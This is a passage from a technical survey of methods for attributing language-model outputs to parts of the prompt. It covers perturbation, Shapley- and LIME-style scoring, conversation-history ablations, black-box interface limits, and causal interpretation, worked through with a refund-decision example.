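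The models sometimes gave the human reply a higher probability when given only LERG_S's top-ranked words than when given the full prompt. Tuan and colleagues take this as a sign that the method leaves out words that make the model less certain. But LERG_S picks words because they make this particular reply more probable, so leaving out the other words can favour this reply over equally good ones.

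In a user study, workers saw only the top 20% of the words in a prompt and had to pick the real reply from four candidates. Two of the wrong candidates came from other conversations and the third from elsewhere in the same conversation. The study covered 200 conversations with prompts of at least ten words, and three workers judged each conversation for each method.

| Words shown | Correct | Confidence, from 1 to 5 |
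|---|---|---|
| LERG_S | 56.03% | 3.35 |
| Shapley without weights | 53.65% | 3.20 |
| LERG_L | 47.97% | 3.24 |
| LIME | 46.37% | 3.26 |
| Gradient | 42.52% | 2.97 |
| Random | 36.15% | 3.00 |
| Attention | 34.75% | 2.81 |

Guessing would score 25%, so even random words help, presumably because they reveal the topic. The 20-point gap between LERG_S and random words is far too large to be due to chance. Tuan and colleagues also call LERG_S significantly better than the Shapley method, but with 600 answers per method, the 2.4-point gap is smaller than its standard error of about 2.9 if the answers are independent. The study measures how well the words help a person identify the reply, not how the model uses them.

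LERG found some links that word alignment would miss. In one reply, "No" depended on the question mark in the prompt and "thanks" on "would like". In another, "hot potato" depended on a phrase about reducing the price of gasoline.

LERG has two important limits. It needs the model's output probabilities, so it can't be used on a service that returns only text. It also explains a reply that a person gave rather than the model's own. If the model's answer to "How are you today?" is "I don't know", LERG can show which words make "Good" more probable without showing that the model would answer differently. The formulas work equally well with the model's own reply, so an auditor who wants to explain what a user saw should use that reply.

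### Whether the model uses the conversation so far

In a longer conversation, the input includes all the earlier messages, and knowing whether the model uses them at all is often more useful than knowing which word matters. *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?* (Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues, 2019) altered the history in ten ways and measured how much the model's perplexity on the human reply rose. These are some of its results on DailyDialog for two small models, a recurrent network with attention and a transformer, the design behind today's language models.

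| Change to the history | Rise for the recurrent network (from 29.65) | Rise for the transformer (from 28.73) |
|---|---|---|
| Words shuffled within each message | 2.82 | 0.15 |
| Messages shuffled | 2.54 | 0.82 |
| All nouns removed | 2.22 | 2.60 |
| First message removed | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Last message removed | 4.84 | 2.43 |
| All but the last message removed | 4.76 | 3.28 |

Shuffling the input words hardly affected the transformer, so it made almost no use of their order. A recurrent model replied "How much is it?" to a conversation about buying a silk coat, and gave the same reply when the words within every message were shuffled. For models like these, presence coding loses little by ignoring word order.

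Such models can use history, even though these changes were small. On a task in which two speakers must work out which friend they share, keeping only the last message raised the recurrent network's perplexity by 32.13, from 10.60. Averages can also hide effects on a few important words, since much of a reply is predictable from the words before it. These models were also tiny by 2026 standards.

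Large language models do react to how a conversation unfolds. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compared tasks given in one message with the same tasks revealed piece by piece. Performance was an average of 30% to 40% lower when the tasks were revealed piece by piece, for strong and weak models alike. Putting all the pieces into a single message did not cause a comparable drop, so the loss didn't come from the way the task had been split. The comparison doesn't identify which earlier messages caused the drop. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) points out that estimating how history changes an answer requires running the same final prompt with and without that history.

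Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, gave four models, including GPT-5.2, full or reduced histories from 350 real conversations and had another language model judge the answers. For three of the four models, the answers were about as good when one-sentence summaries replaced the model's earlier replies, or when only the last exchange was kept, as they were with the full history. Removing the whole history made the answers clearly worse, although 36.4% of the user messages could be answered without it. A message that made no difference to the quality of an answer might still have determined particular words in it.

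Sometimes the conversation history made answers worse. In one conversation the user asked for code for one data-analysis method and then for another, and the model carried over a setting that was wrong for the second. Huang and colleagues had a language model look for such errors in GPT-5.2's answers, and it flagged 104 of 729. For the 96 flagged answers in the three most common categories, they replaced the model's earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and generated the answers again. None of the new answers was flagged. This isn't very surprising, because a model can't carry over a mistake from a reply it no longer receives. The replacement text also affected at least one answer, in which GPT-5.2 apologised for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier replies.

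Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, used a milder replacement. They took 2,973 conversations in which five models had received a task piece by piece, replaced all but the model's final reply with "Acknowledged", and had the model write the final reply again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577 because large gains and losses partly offset each other. On tasks with a right or wrong result, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Scores rose by 0.223 on function-calling tasks and fell by 0.133 on programming tasks. In a subset of 264 conversations, repeating "Acknowledged" to match the length of the original replies gave nearly the same gain as using it once, so the gain didn't come from shortening the history.

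They then replaced one reply at a time, much like leaving out one word at a time but with whole messages. After each replacement, the model rewrote its later replies, while the user's messages stayed the same. Of 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version, 63.7% improved after at least one replacement. On average, 57.6% of the replacements in a conversation made no difference, and a reply's closeness to the end barely predicted the effect of replacing it.

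Chance probably accounts for some of the improvements. Li and colleagues chose conversations that had gone badly and compared each altered run with the original, not with an unaltered rerun. They tried about six replacements per conversation. If an unaltered rerun turned a failure into a success 5% of the time, six independent reruns would produce at least one success in 26% of conversations. Such variation is plausible even at temperature zero. When they repeated 60 of the strongest replacements twice, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

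Like fixed-output scoring, keeping the user's messages fixed leaves out part of the influence. If the model had asked a question instead of guessing, the user would have answered it, and the rest of the conversation would have been different. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results exclude this effect. An analyst could include it by having a simulated user respond to each altered conversation, but the result would then depend on the simulator as well as the model.

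## Applying the method to large language models behind an interface

Suppose a shop uses a commercial language model to decide on refunds. Each prompt is about 2,000 words long and contains the shop's policy, the order history and the customer's messages. The model refuses one request, and the shop wants to know which part of the prompt led to the refusal. The shop can alter the prompt and see how the answer changes, but testing 2,000 words takes many queries. The interface may return only text, and the same prompt may lead to a refusal in one run and a partial refund in the next.

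### What the interface returns

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, note that token probabilities are easy to get from a self-hosted model but not from one behind a chatbot or a vendor's interface. The obstacle is often the interface rather than the model. For example, Monteiro Paes and colleagues queried Flan-UL2, a model with public weights, through a hosted service that didn't provide log-probabilities, so they had to rely on its text output alone.

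Interfaces that do return probabilities differ in which ones they return, and this determines how much of fixed-output scoring is possible.

| What the interface returns | What the analyst can measure |
|---|---|
| Text only | Whether particular words or claims come back, and how similar the new answer is to the original |
| The probability of each token the model has just written | The probability of the original answer, but only up to the point where the new answer departs from it |
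| The most likely alternatives at each position as well | Also the probability of the original token at the point of departure, if that token is on the list |
| The probability of any text the analyst supplies | Full fixed-output scoring |

Models from the same provider can differ in which token probabilities they return, and the provider can change what a model returns. The analyst should check the documentation for the exact model version and send a test query before planning the study. If the interface lists only a few alternative tokens, it helps to ask for a one-word answer, yes or no, because both words will usually be on the list. But adding "Answer yes or no" changes the prompt, and the model may give a different answer without writing out its reasons.

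If the interface returns only text, the analyst can estimate a probability by repeating the query. If 24 of 40 answers refuse the refund, the estimated probability of refusal is 0.60, with a standard error of about 0.08. Reducing that error to 0.01 would take about 2,400 queries. An interface that scores supplied text gives the probability of a fixed answer in a single query.

### Turning an answer into a number

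Monteiro Paes and colleagues designed their framework, MExGen, mainly for text-only access. It compares each new answer with the original one and feeds the resulting output score into the regression. They tried several scores:

- **Sim** converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and takes the cosine similarity of the two lists.
- **BERTScore** does this for every token in its context, matches similar tokens across the two answers and combines the similarities.
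- **BARTScore** gives the new answer to a second language model and measures how probable that model finds the original answer as its output. A variant called SUMM, which they reconstructed from the code of a popular explanation library, behaves almost identically.
- **Log NLI** uses a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, and takes the log-odds that it does. It can check both directions.

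These scores can disagree about the same pair of answers. "We can refund this order" and "We cannot refund this order" share nearly all their words, so a similarity score may barely reflect the difference, while a test of whether one answer follows from the other should. In the experiments, BERTScore and SUMM ranked the parts of the input fairly similarly, with rank correlations of 0.75 for a summariser and 0.83 for a question-answering model.

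Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend using log-probabilities when they are available, because the resulting explanations did well whichever output score was used to test them. They found no clear winner among the scores that work without log-probabilities. BERTScore came closest to the log-probability ranking on the summariser, and tied with SUMM on the question-answering model.

The shop wants to explain a decision, so it has the simpler option of recording each answer as a refusal, a partial refund or a full refund. A whole-text score would also fall when the model only reworded its apology, so the explanation would mix the causes of the refusal with the causes of the wording.

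### Working from sentences down to words

C-LIME, the regression in MExGen, uses about ten queries for each part of the input. A 2,000-word prompt would therefore take about 20,000 queries if every word were a separate part. To reduce this number, MExGen starts with sentences and splits only the most important ones into smaller parts. If the prompt has 100 sentences of 20 words each, the first round takes 1,000 queries. If the analyst then splits five sentences into words, the second round has 95 sentences and 100 words, or 195 parts, and takes another 1,950 queries. The total is 2,950 queries, about 15% of the number needed when every word is a separate part.

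The number of queries grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, and each query contains nearly the whole prompt. The 20,000 queries would send about 40 million words to the model, and the 2,950 queries about 6 million. Doubling the length of the prompt doubles both the number of queries and the length of each one, so word-by-word analysis sends four times as many words.

MExGen divides the text by grammar instead of by tokens. A parser finds the sentences and words, and cuts sentences into phrases of at most ten tokens. The analyst can exclude parts such as punctuation or the fixed wording of a template. In the refund prompt, the instruction to decide on the refund is worth excluding, since removing it would obviously change the answer.

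In the summarisation experiments, Monteiro Paes and colleagues rescaled the sentence scores to between −1 and 1 and split every sentence whose score was more than about 0.3 to 0.5 from zero, up to a maximum of three. For question answering, they split only the highest-scoring sentence. This rule can miss a sentence whose words matter. In "The customer returned the item unused but lost the receipt", the first half supports a refund and the second half counts against it. Removing the whole sentence may change the output little, so the analyst would not split it.

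Repeated information is a bigger problem for long prompts. C-LIME alters at most three parts at a time, which keeps the variants close to the original. But if the policy and a later message both mention the 30-day deadline, removing either sentence alone changes nothing, because the other remains. Even if all 1,000 variants lacked three sentences, any particular pair would be missing together only 0.6 times on average. The regression would score both sentences near zero, although the deadline determined the answer. An analyst who notices the repetition can treat the two sentences as one part.

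*TokenSHAP* (2024) estimates Shapley values for the tokens of a prompt from a random sample of token combinations, plus some that it always includes. This can work for a one-line question. For the refund prompt, comparing the outputs with and without each word just once could take up to 4,000 queries, and many of the sampled prompts would lack half their words. A chat model may respond to such a prompt by asking what the customer means, and the estimate would then partly measure which words keep the prompt intelligible.

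### How well MExGen did

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, the default method for text in the SHAP library. PartitionSHAP groups tokens into clusters and gives every token in a cluster the same score. The researchers allowed it at least as many queries as MExGen's two main methods. The table gives the area under the perturbation curve up to 20% of the tokens, and higher is better. XSUM and CNN/DM are collections of news articles to summarise, and SQuAD contains questions about short passages.

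| Data and model | PartitionSHAP | Leaving out one part at a time | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBart | 10.7 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 20.0 | 18.4 | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| CNN/DM, DistilBart | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/DM, Flan-UL2 | 30.7 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 59.4 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

They conclude that C-LIME consistently did best, although L-SHAP tied with it in one row and beat it in another. The large gains over PartitionSHAP are all on DistilBart, a small summariser whose log-probabilities they could read. On Flan-UL2, the only model they treated as returning text alone, C-LIME led by 1.3 and 1.0 points. The figures come from 100 articles per collection and 200 questions, so differences that small may not hold on other data.

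Leaving out one part at a time is useful when queries are limited, because it takes one query per part instead of ten. It performed nearly as well on DistilBart and SQuAD, but worse than PartitionSHAP on Flan-UL2. For a first look at 100 sentences, 100 queries may be enough to find those that most obviously affect the output.

The survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners used ten XSUM articles with DistilBart's summaries. Participants saw the same text highlighted in two ways, one based on BERTScore and the other on log-probability, and chose the version that better explained how the model had produced the summary. With C-LIME, 54.5% chose BERTScore, 35.2% chose log-probability and the rest saw no difference. With L-SHAP, 60.2% chose BERTScore and 34.1% chose log-probability. When asked which version they preferred, 62.5% chose BERTScore with C-LIME and 64.8% with L-SHAP. Monteiro Paes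 and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations may sometimes be no worse when only the model's text output is available.

Participants' preference for BERTScore is weak evidence that it describes the model better, because their ratings didn't follow the automated test in the other comparison. They rated C-LIME significantly above L-SHAP, although the two had the same area on this model and dataset. They didn't rate it significantly above PartitionSHAP, whose area was about a quarter smaller. BERTScore may simply highlight passages that resemble the summary, which readers would find convincing.

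### When the same prompt gives different answers

When answers vary between runs, text-only scores make every part of the prompt seem to matter a little. The original answer is identical to itself, so BERTScore or cosine similarity gives the unaltered prompt a score of 1. If a second run of the same prompt gives an answer with a similarity of 0.90, then leaving out an irrelevant sentence will also appear to lower the score by 0.10. Running the unaltered prompt several times and using the average similarity of those answers as the baseline corrects this error.

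The variation also limits how small an effect the analyst can detect. Suppose the similarity varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.10, and removing a sentence lowers it by 0.05. Detecting this 80% of the time at the usual 5% level takes about 63 answers with the sentence and 63 without it. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation but may not remove it. Shilpika and colleagues note that graphics processors can give slightly different log-probabilities for the same prompt, because rounding depends on the order of additions. If two words are nearly tied, this difference can change which one the model outputs, and therefore the rest of the answer.

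Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, build a method around this problem, which they call distribution-based sensitivity analysis, or DBSA. It asks whether swapping a word changes the answers by more than they already vary:

1. Choose a word in the prompt and find a few close substitutes. Rauba and colleagues had GPT-4 write them. For "Defendant", they were "Accused", "Respondent" and "Litigant".
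2. Collect a set of answers to the original prompt and another to the prompt with the substitute. Their code uses 40 answers by default, and they set the temperature to 1.
3. Convert every answer into an embedding and measure the distance between the two sets.
4. Estimate how often a distance that large would arise by chance.
5. Repeat this for the other substitutes and the other words, and average the results for each word.

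The measure in the third step is the energy distance. If x and x′ are answers to the original prompt, y and y′ are answers to the altered one, and d is the distance between two embeddings, it is

E = 2 × mean d(x, y) − mean d(x, x′) − mean d(y, y′)

For example, suppose the average distance is 0.20 among the original answers, 0.22 among the altered ones and 0.26 between the two sets. The energy distance is then 2 × 0.26 − 0.20 − 0.22 = 0.10. The paper's main text gives the formula with a similarity instead of a distance, which would reverse the sign, but the code uses a distance.

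Even when a swap has no effect, E calculated from a sample tends to be slightly above zero. With 40 answers in each set and an average distance of 0.20 between different answers, its expected value is 0.01. A picture that shades words by their relative scores will therefore have a darkest word even if no word matters, so the test in the fourth step is essential. The test randomly splits the 80 answers into two groups of 40, recalculates E, and repeats this 500 times. If 10 of the 500 values are at least as large as the original E, the p-value is 0.02.

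Rauba and colleagues chose the energy distance partly because it can detect more than a change in the average. With the cosine distance they used, it loses that advantage. The cosine distance between two embeddings of length 1 is 1 minus their product, and substituting this into the formula reduces it to

E = ‖average embedding of x − average embedding of y‖²

Suppose the model always offers a partial refund for the original prompt, but for the altered prompt offers a full refund half the time and nothing the other half. If the average embedding stays the same, E is zero, even though every customer gets a different answer than before. The same formula with ordinary straight-line distance would detect the change. Rauba and colleagues also tried that distance and found that it ranked the words similarly, so the difference may not have mattered for their prompts.

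#### How much evidence there is

Forty answers each to the original and altered prompts give 1,600 pairs, but these pairs come from only 80 answers. Each answer appears in 40 pairs, so one odd answer shifts 40 distances. Suppose a quarter of the variation in the distances comes from which original answer is in the pair and another quarter from which altered answer is. The true standard error of the average distance is then about 4.5 times the value for 1,600 independent measurements. A significance test that treats the pairs as independent would therefore produce many false alarms.

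DBSA's main test avoids treating pairwise similarities as independent because it shuffles whole answers and then recalculates all the distances. The paper's appendix includes an alternative test that shuffles single numbers. If an analyst gives that test the pairwise similarities, its p-values will be too small because it treats the similarities as independent.

At the 5% level, testing many words also produces about five false positives for every 100 words that have no effect, and Rauba and colleagues describe no correction for this. They do average the p-values over the substitutes for each word. If each word has three substitutes and the tests are independent, the average falls below 0.05 for only about one in 1,800 words that have no effect. The average is therefore no longer a p-value in the usual sense, and the test is far stricter than a 5% test.

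Averaging the p-values for a word's substitutes is strict enough to hide real effects. If one substitute changes the answers drastically and the other two don't, the p-values might be 0.001, 0.50 and 0.60. Their average is 0.37, so the word's effect doesn't look significant. In a clinical example, Rauba and colleagues found that none of the five highest-scoring words was significant and concluded that the model was stable, but the averaging alone could produce that result.

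An analyst can instead test three substitutes for each of 100 words separately, which makes 300 tests, and accept only p-values below 0.05/300, or about 0.00017. Each test then needs at least 6,000 shuffles, since 500 are too few to measure such a small probability, but shuffling needs no new queries. Getting 40 answers for each of the 300 altered prompts takes 12,000 queries. The algorithm as Rauba and colleagues write it also draws new answers to the original prompt for every substitute, which doubles the number to 24,000. Reusing one set of original answers saves nearly half of these queries, but if that set is unusual, it raises the scores of all the words.

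With enough answers, almost any swap will become statistically significant, because changing a word nearly always shifts the model's probabilities a little. The size of E then matters more, and it is best judged against the value that harmless edits produce. A substitute can also change the facts in the prompt. In the paper's legal example, the prompt describes a contract under California law, and "California" was among the most influential words. If its substitutes were other states, a competent adviser's answer should change too.

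Rauba and colleagues also compared the word rankings of seven models. The rank correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which they mention as an example of higher agreement, was only 0.14. The comparison doesn't include the correlation between two runs on the same model. A correlation of 0.90 between two GPT-4 runs would mean that the models really do respond to different words, while 0.20 would mean that most of the difference could be chance.

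### Methods that need probabilities

Access to probabilities removes most of the noise from sampling, so several methods depend on having that access. According to *AttriBoT*, *ContextCite* scores the original answer once for each shortened text and fits its lasso to the change in log-odds. It can work with few queries if only a few sentences matter. In one experiment, *ContextCite* counted a sentence as relevant to a statement in the answer if removing the sentence changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two.

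*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) supports using a simple weighted sum, reporting that such sums can accurately predict the effects of removing sources. Its method uses attention weights, which a closed interface doesn't return.

AttriBoT approximates the results of leaving out one source at a time, with less computation. One of its techniques uses a smaller model as a stand-in to select which sources to test further. An analyst could try this on a commercial model, using an open model to reduce 100 sentences to 20 and then testing those with 200 queries instead of testing all 100 with 1,000. But the commercial model may have relied on one of the 80 sentences the open model ruled out, which the analyst would never test. In AttriBoT's experiments, using a smaller stand-in or a shorter list likewise saved time but made the results less faithful.

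Shilpika and colleagues' method compares the probability of an answer r when the prompt p is complete with its probability when the value of one token is unknown:

A = log [P(r | p) / P(r | p with token i unknown)]

To calculate the lower probability, the method puts every token in the vocabulary into position i, scores the answer each time, and averages the scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to that replacement in context. A language model predicts only forwards, so the weight combines the probability of the replacement given the preceding text with the probability of the rest of the prompt once the replacement is in place.

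Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.20 with the original token and an average of 0.04 with the others, and the model gives the original token a probability of 0.25 in that position. With the token unknown, the answer has a probability of 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.08, and the score is ln(0.20/0.08), or about 0.92. If the surrounding text raises the original token's probability to 0.95, the score falls to about 0.04. Pham and colleagues found this problem with fill-in models, where predictable words get scores near zero regardless of how the model being explained uses them. The score can never exceed −ln q, where q is the original token's probability in its position.

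Shilpika and colleagues observe that tokens with scores near zero are usually predictable from context, and they suggest treating exceptions as a sign that a model's training has not converged. Part of this pattern follows from the formula, because a predictable token can't have a high score, but the exceptions may still be informative.

One example from Shilpika and colleagues shows how a negative score can help improve a prompt. A question about NASA's Cassini probe began with the label "Passage", which the model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, split into "Pass" and "age". The token "age" had a negative score, meaning that other tokens in its place would have made the model's rather garbled answer more probable. The model favoured "entence". When they changed the label to "Sentence", or even to the nonsense word "Passentence", the model gave a coherent answer.

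The method needs no user settings or access to the network's internal values, but it does need full probabilities and a lot of computation. A 30-token prompt with a vocabulary of 100,000 would require scoring 3 million altered prompts, too many for a commercial interface. Shilpika and colleagues suggest limiting the sum to the most probable replacements. They tested eight models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, on seven prompts. In most cases the scores did better than five other methods or came close, but seven prompts are too few to establish a general ranking.

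### Training a substitute for the queries

A company that wants to explain thousands of answers may prefer to pay for queries once rather than for each answer. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, from August 2026, introduces ESCI, a method that needs no queries to the language model after training.

ESCI first collects 20,000 prompts with the model's answers and trains a network to give each prompt-answer pair a number called an energy, which should be low when the two belong together. During training the network also receives false pairs, such as part of a prompt with part of the answer to a different one, so it has to learn which sentences go together and not just the model's general style. A second network then learns to select prompt sentences. Its training rewards a selection if it is short, its sentences fit the output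 sentence well, and the remaining prompt sentences fit it badly.

In the main test, a language model wrote short biographies from lists of facts. The score is how much the selected facts support an output sentence minus how much the other facts support it. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on three measures of support.

| Method | Entailment | Cosine similarity | Scaled log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
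| LIME with text-only queries | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Matching words between facts and output | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Asking the model to explain itself | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

ESCI clearly beat random selection, but LIME, which queries the model, did better on all three measures, and the same was true for Gemma-2-9B. The gap between LIME and ESCI is small on entailment, which the paper treats as the most reliable measure. The paper attributes the large gaps on the other two to shared wording. This is plausible because a biography often copies its facts nearly word for word, which also explains why simple word matching did so well. The paper also claims that ESCI beats the models' own explanations. On entailment, this is true for Llama but not for Gemma, whose own explanations scored 0.289 against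 ESCI's 0.228.

The paper calculates that ESCI breaks even with LIME on total queries after 20 prompts, because the paper's version of LIME used 1,000 queries for a typical prompt of 15 sentences, which is a high number for LIME. At C-LIME's ten queries per sentence, the same prompt takes 150 queries, and ESCI breaks even after about 133 prompts. Leaving out one sentence at a time takes 15 queries, so ESCI would need more than 1,300 prompts to break even. The trained networks are also specific to one task, so the shop couldn't use networks trained on biographies to explain its refunds. If the provider replaced the language model, the shop would presumably have to collect new answers and train again.

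The paper describes its approach as observational rather than causal. ESCI reports which prompt sentences usually accompany output sentences like the one being explained, without removing any of them from the prompt. In one example, a user asked why people say "half a dozen" and added "Explain like I'm five." For one sentence of the reply, ESCI gave 82% of the weight to that request and 18% to the question, while GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, when prompted to assign the weights, put most of the weight on the question. Either attribution could be right, since the reply was in a style suited to a child. Resending the prompt a few times without the request would help settle it.

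A company with many similar prompts could therefore use ESCI to pick a few candidate sentences for each answer. It could then use its queries to test the effect of removing those sentences and a few others chosen at random. The random removals would show how often ESCI misses a sentence that affects the answer.

### Models that reason before they answer

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before the answer. This adds another route from the prompt to the output. If z is the reasoning, the probability of an answer under an altered prompt x̃ is

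P(answer | x̃) = Σ P(z | x̃) × P(answer | x̃, z)

where the sum runs over all the reasoning the model might write. The formula has the same form as the one for "charmante", with the reasoning in the place of the earlier French words. A free-generation test measures the total effect of a change to the prompt, including whatever passes through the reasoning.

In the earlier refund prompt, the policy allows 30 days and the customer bought the item 35 days ago. Suppose that, in its reasoning, the model concludes 95% of the time that the deadline has passed when the prompt contains "35", and 5% of the time when it contains "25". Suppose also that it refuses the refund in 98% of cases when it reaches that conclusion and in 10% when it doesn't. The probability of a refusal is then about 0.94 with "35" and 0.14 with "25", so the number has a very large effect.

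Suppose the analyst keeps the original reasoning and scores only the refusal. The model receives a prompt with "25" followed by reasoning that says the deadline has passed, and it will probably still refuse. The number then seems to have almost no influence, because the fixed reasoning still reflects the original number. Scoring the answer without any reasoning doesn't solve this, because a model that answers immediately may decide differently. The analyst can separate the direct effect from the effect through the reasoning only if they can supply their own reasoning. If the provider hides the reasoning or returns only a summary, queries can measure only the combined effect.

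For the shop, the combined effect is the relevant one, because the customer receives only the final decision. But measuring it requires generating more tokens. If the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning per query, MExGen's 2,950 queries produce about 6 million tokens, not counting the answers. A limit of 256 tokens per answer, which Rauba and colleagues used, could cut the output off before the decision. The reasoning may also differ between runs, which can make the answers vary more, so the analyst should measure that variation on the unaltered prompt before choosing the number of repeats.

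## What the results do and do not establish about causes

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call SOCRAT a causal framework and describe its explanations as sets of input and output words that are "causally related". People who can send a model any text they like are in a good position to make causal claims about it. The argument goes as follows:

1. The analyst decides what each input contains.
2. Apart from the input and chance, nothing that affects the output differs between the queries.
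3. So if the outputs differ by more than chance, the differences between the inputs caused this.

The first premise makes this an experiment. Suppose the shop from the refund example finds in its records that the model refuses more often when customers write "urgent". Customers may write "urgent" mainly when they have missed the deadline, and the missed deadline may explain the refusals. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses Judea Pearl's causal notation for this distinction. E(Y | X = x) is the average output in cases where X happened to be x, while E(Y | do(X = x)) is the average output when somebody sets X to x. The shop can measure the second quantity by sending the same prompts with and without "urgent".

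The second premise can fail without the analyst noticing. A provider may update the model during a study, or the service may remember earlier conversations. If the analyst sends all the variants with "nurse" on Monday and all those with "doctor" on Tuesday, an update on Monday night will look like an effect of the noun. Sending the variants in random order, each in a new conversation, prevents this.

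The conclusion also applies only to the model. Janzing and colleagues distinguish an object's real features from the values fed into the algorithm. Changing "35 days" to "25 days" in the refund prompt shows how the model reacts to the number, but not what would have happened if the customer had really come ten days earlier. That customer would probably have written a different message, perhaps without an apology for being late.

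### Crediting a single word

If "The nurse is charming" and "The doctor is charming" reliably get different translations, changing the noun caused the difference, because the sentences are otherwise identical. But one published variant of "Students said they looked forward to his class" is "Students said they can go to that class", which replaces three words. If a German word then disappears from the translation, the comparison shows only that the three replacements together caused this.

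To attribute a change in the output to one input word, the analyst needs that word's presence to vary independently of the rest of the sentence. The analyst also needs either a correct model of how the words act together or a comparison that works without one.

Deleting words at random meets the first requirement, but it does not justify the regression. Freedman (2008) makes this point in *Randomization Does Not Justify Logistic Regression* about experiments in which a random draw decides who gets a treatment. The draw makes the two groups alike on average, so comparing their success rates is sound, but the draw gives no reason to believe that a logistic equation describes the results.

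In the invented data, "charmante" appeared in 45% of outputs when the input contained "nurse" and 15% when it didn't. If the analyst chose the deletions at random, this 30-point difference estimates the average causal effect of "nurse" over these variants. In log-odds, the difference is ln(0.45/0.55) − ln(0.15/0.85), or about 1.53, but the regression without a prior gave "nurse" a score of 3.04. If the logistic equation is correct, 3.04 is the effect on the log-odds with "charming" held fixed, and 1.53 is the change in the overall log-odds. If the equation is wrong, it's unclear what 3.04 measures.

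Freedman simulated experiments in which the equation was wrong. With 5,000 subjects, the coefficient averaged 1.134, while the true difference in log-odds was 0.939. With a different second variable in the equation, the coefficient was about 3, although the true difference was still near 1.

Freedman therefore recommends comparing the plain rates before fitting anything. The fitted equation can also be used only for predictions, by calculating every variant's result with the word present and again with it absent, then comparing the averages. In the simulations, this came very close to the true value even though the equation was wrong. Freedman assumes an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit with an intercept, so this result may not hold for SOCRAT, which has a prior and no intercept. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) also warns that regression can easily take researchers beyond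 what randomisation justifies, and suggests getting much of the benefit from a better design instead. For a sentence, this could mean making equal numbers of variants for every combination of the words that matter most.

### Random deletions and generated sentences

SOCRAT's autoencoder also generates its variants at random, so the argument about whole inputs applies to them too. Random deletion, however, uses a separate draw for each word. The autoencoder draws one code for the whole sentence, and that code determines which words are kept, which new ones appear and in what order.

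Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also published 15 variants of "The part you play in making the news is very important". Five of them contain "you". "Part" is in only one of those five, but in eight of the ten variants without "you". If an output word depended only on "part", it would appear in the translations of 20% of the variants with "you" and 80% of those without it, and a simple comparison would show "you" having a strong negative effect.

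A regression can correct for "part" because presence coding has a column for it, but it can't correct for words the autoencoder adds, which have no column. The autoencoder added "also" to four of the ten variants without "you" and to none of the five that kept "you". Any effect of "also" on the translation could therefore look like an effect of removing "you". Fifteen variants are too few to show that these patterns would continue in a larger sample, but nothing in the method prevents them.

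Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, criticise SOCRAT on related grounds. They treat a neural network as a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each variable from its causes. In their view, regression learns only correlations and reveals a causal effect only if it accounts for all the common causes. This objection doesn't hold for random deletions, because they have no common cause with anything else in the sentence, though the regression equation remains doubtful there, as Freedman explains. The objection does hold for the autoencoder, because its code is a common cause of the lost words and the new ones, and the regression includes only the lost ones.

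Using a language model to fill randomly chosen gaps in the input is still a randomized experiment, as long as the analyst keeps every variant. Discarding variants that read badly would make the inputs that keep a given word differ in other ways from those that lose it.

Grouping the variants by their finished text can also make the groups differ, because BERT restores "nurse" more often when the surrounding words suggest it. For a causal claim, it is safer to group the variants by the codes drawn at the start and divide the difference between the groups by the share of gaps that BERT filled with another word. This gives the average effect over the sentences where BERT used another word. Medical researchers likewise compare patients by the treatment they were randomly assigned, even if some never took it, and Freedman notes that this takes full advantage of the randomisation.

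### What should replace a missing word

The choice of replacements matters for causal claims even when the deletions are random. Janzing and colleagues compare conditional replacements, which take account of the remaining inputs, with interventional replacements, which ignore them. In their example, a model outputs its first input and ignores its second, but the two inputs are always equal in the data, and each has the value 1 in half of the cases.

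Suppose both inputs are 1. With conditional replacements, keeping only the second input raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, because the first input must then be 1 as well. If the first input is already kept, keeping the second as well changes nothing. The second input's Shapley value is therefore 0.25, even though the model never uses it. With interventional replacements, its value is zero.

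Fill-in models can also make a word appear to affect the output when it doesn't. Suppose a translator sets the gender of a French noun only from the English noun, and an analyst hides "dancer" in "The dancer smoothed the skirt". With "skirt" visible, BERT may fill the gap with nouns that the translator makes feminine 80% of the time, compared with 40% when "skirt" is hidden too. "Skirt" then appears to raise the share of feminine nouns by 40 percentage points, although the translator doesn't use it to set the gender. Drawing the nouns from a fixed list would remove this false effect.

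Janzing and colleagues conclude that interventional replacements are correct and that Lundberg and Lee's definition of a missing input is wrong. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's usual shortcut of drawing replacements independently is better than the definition it approximates.

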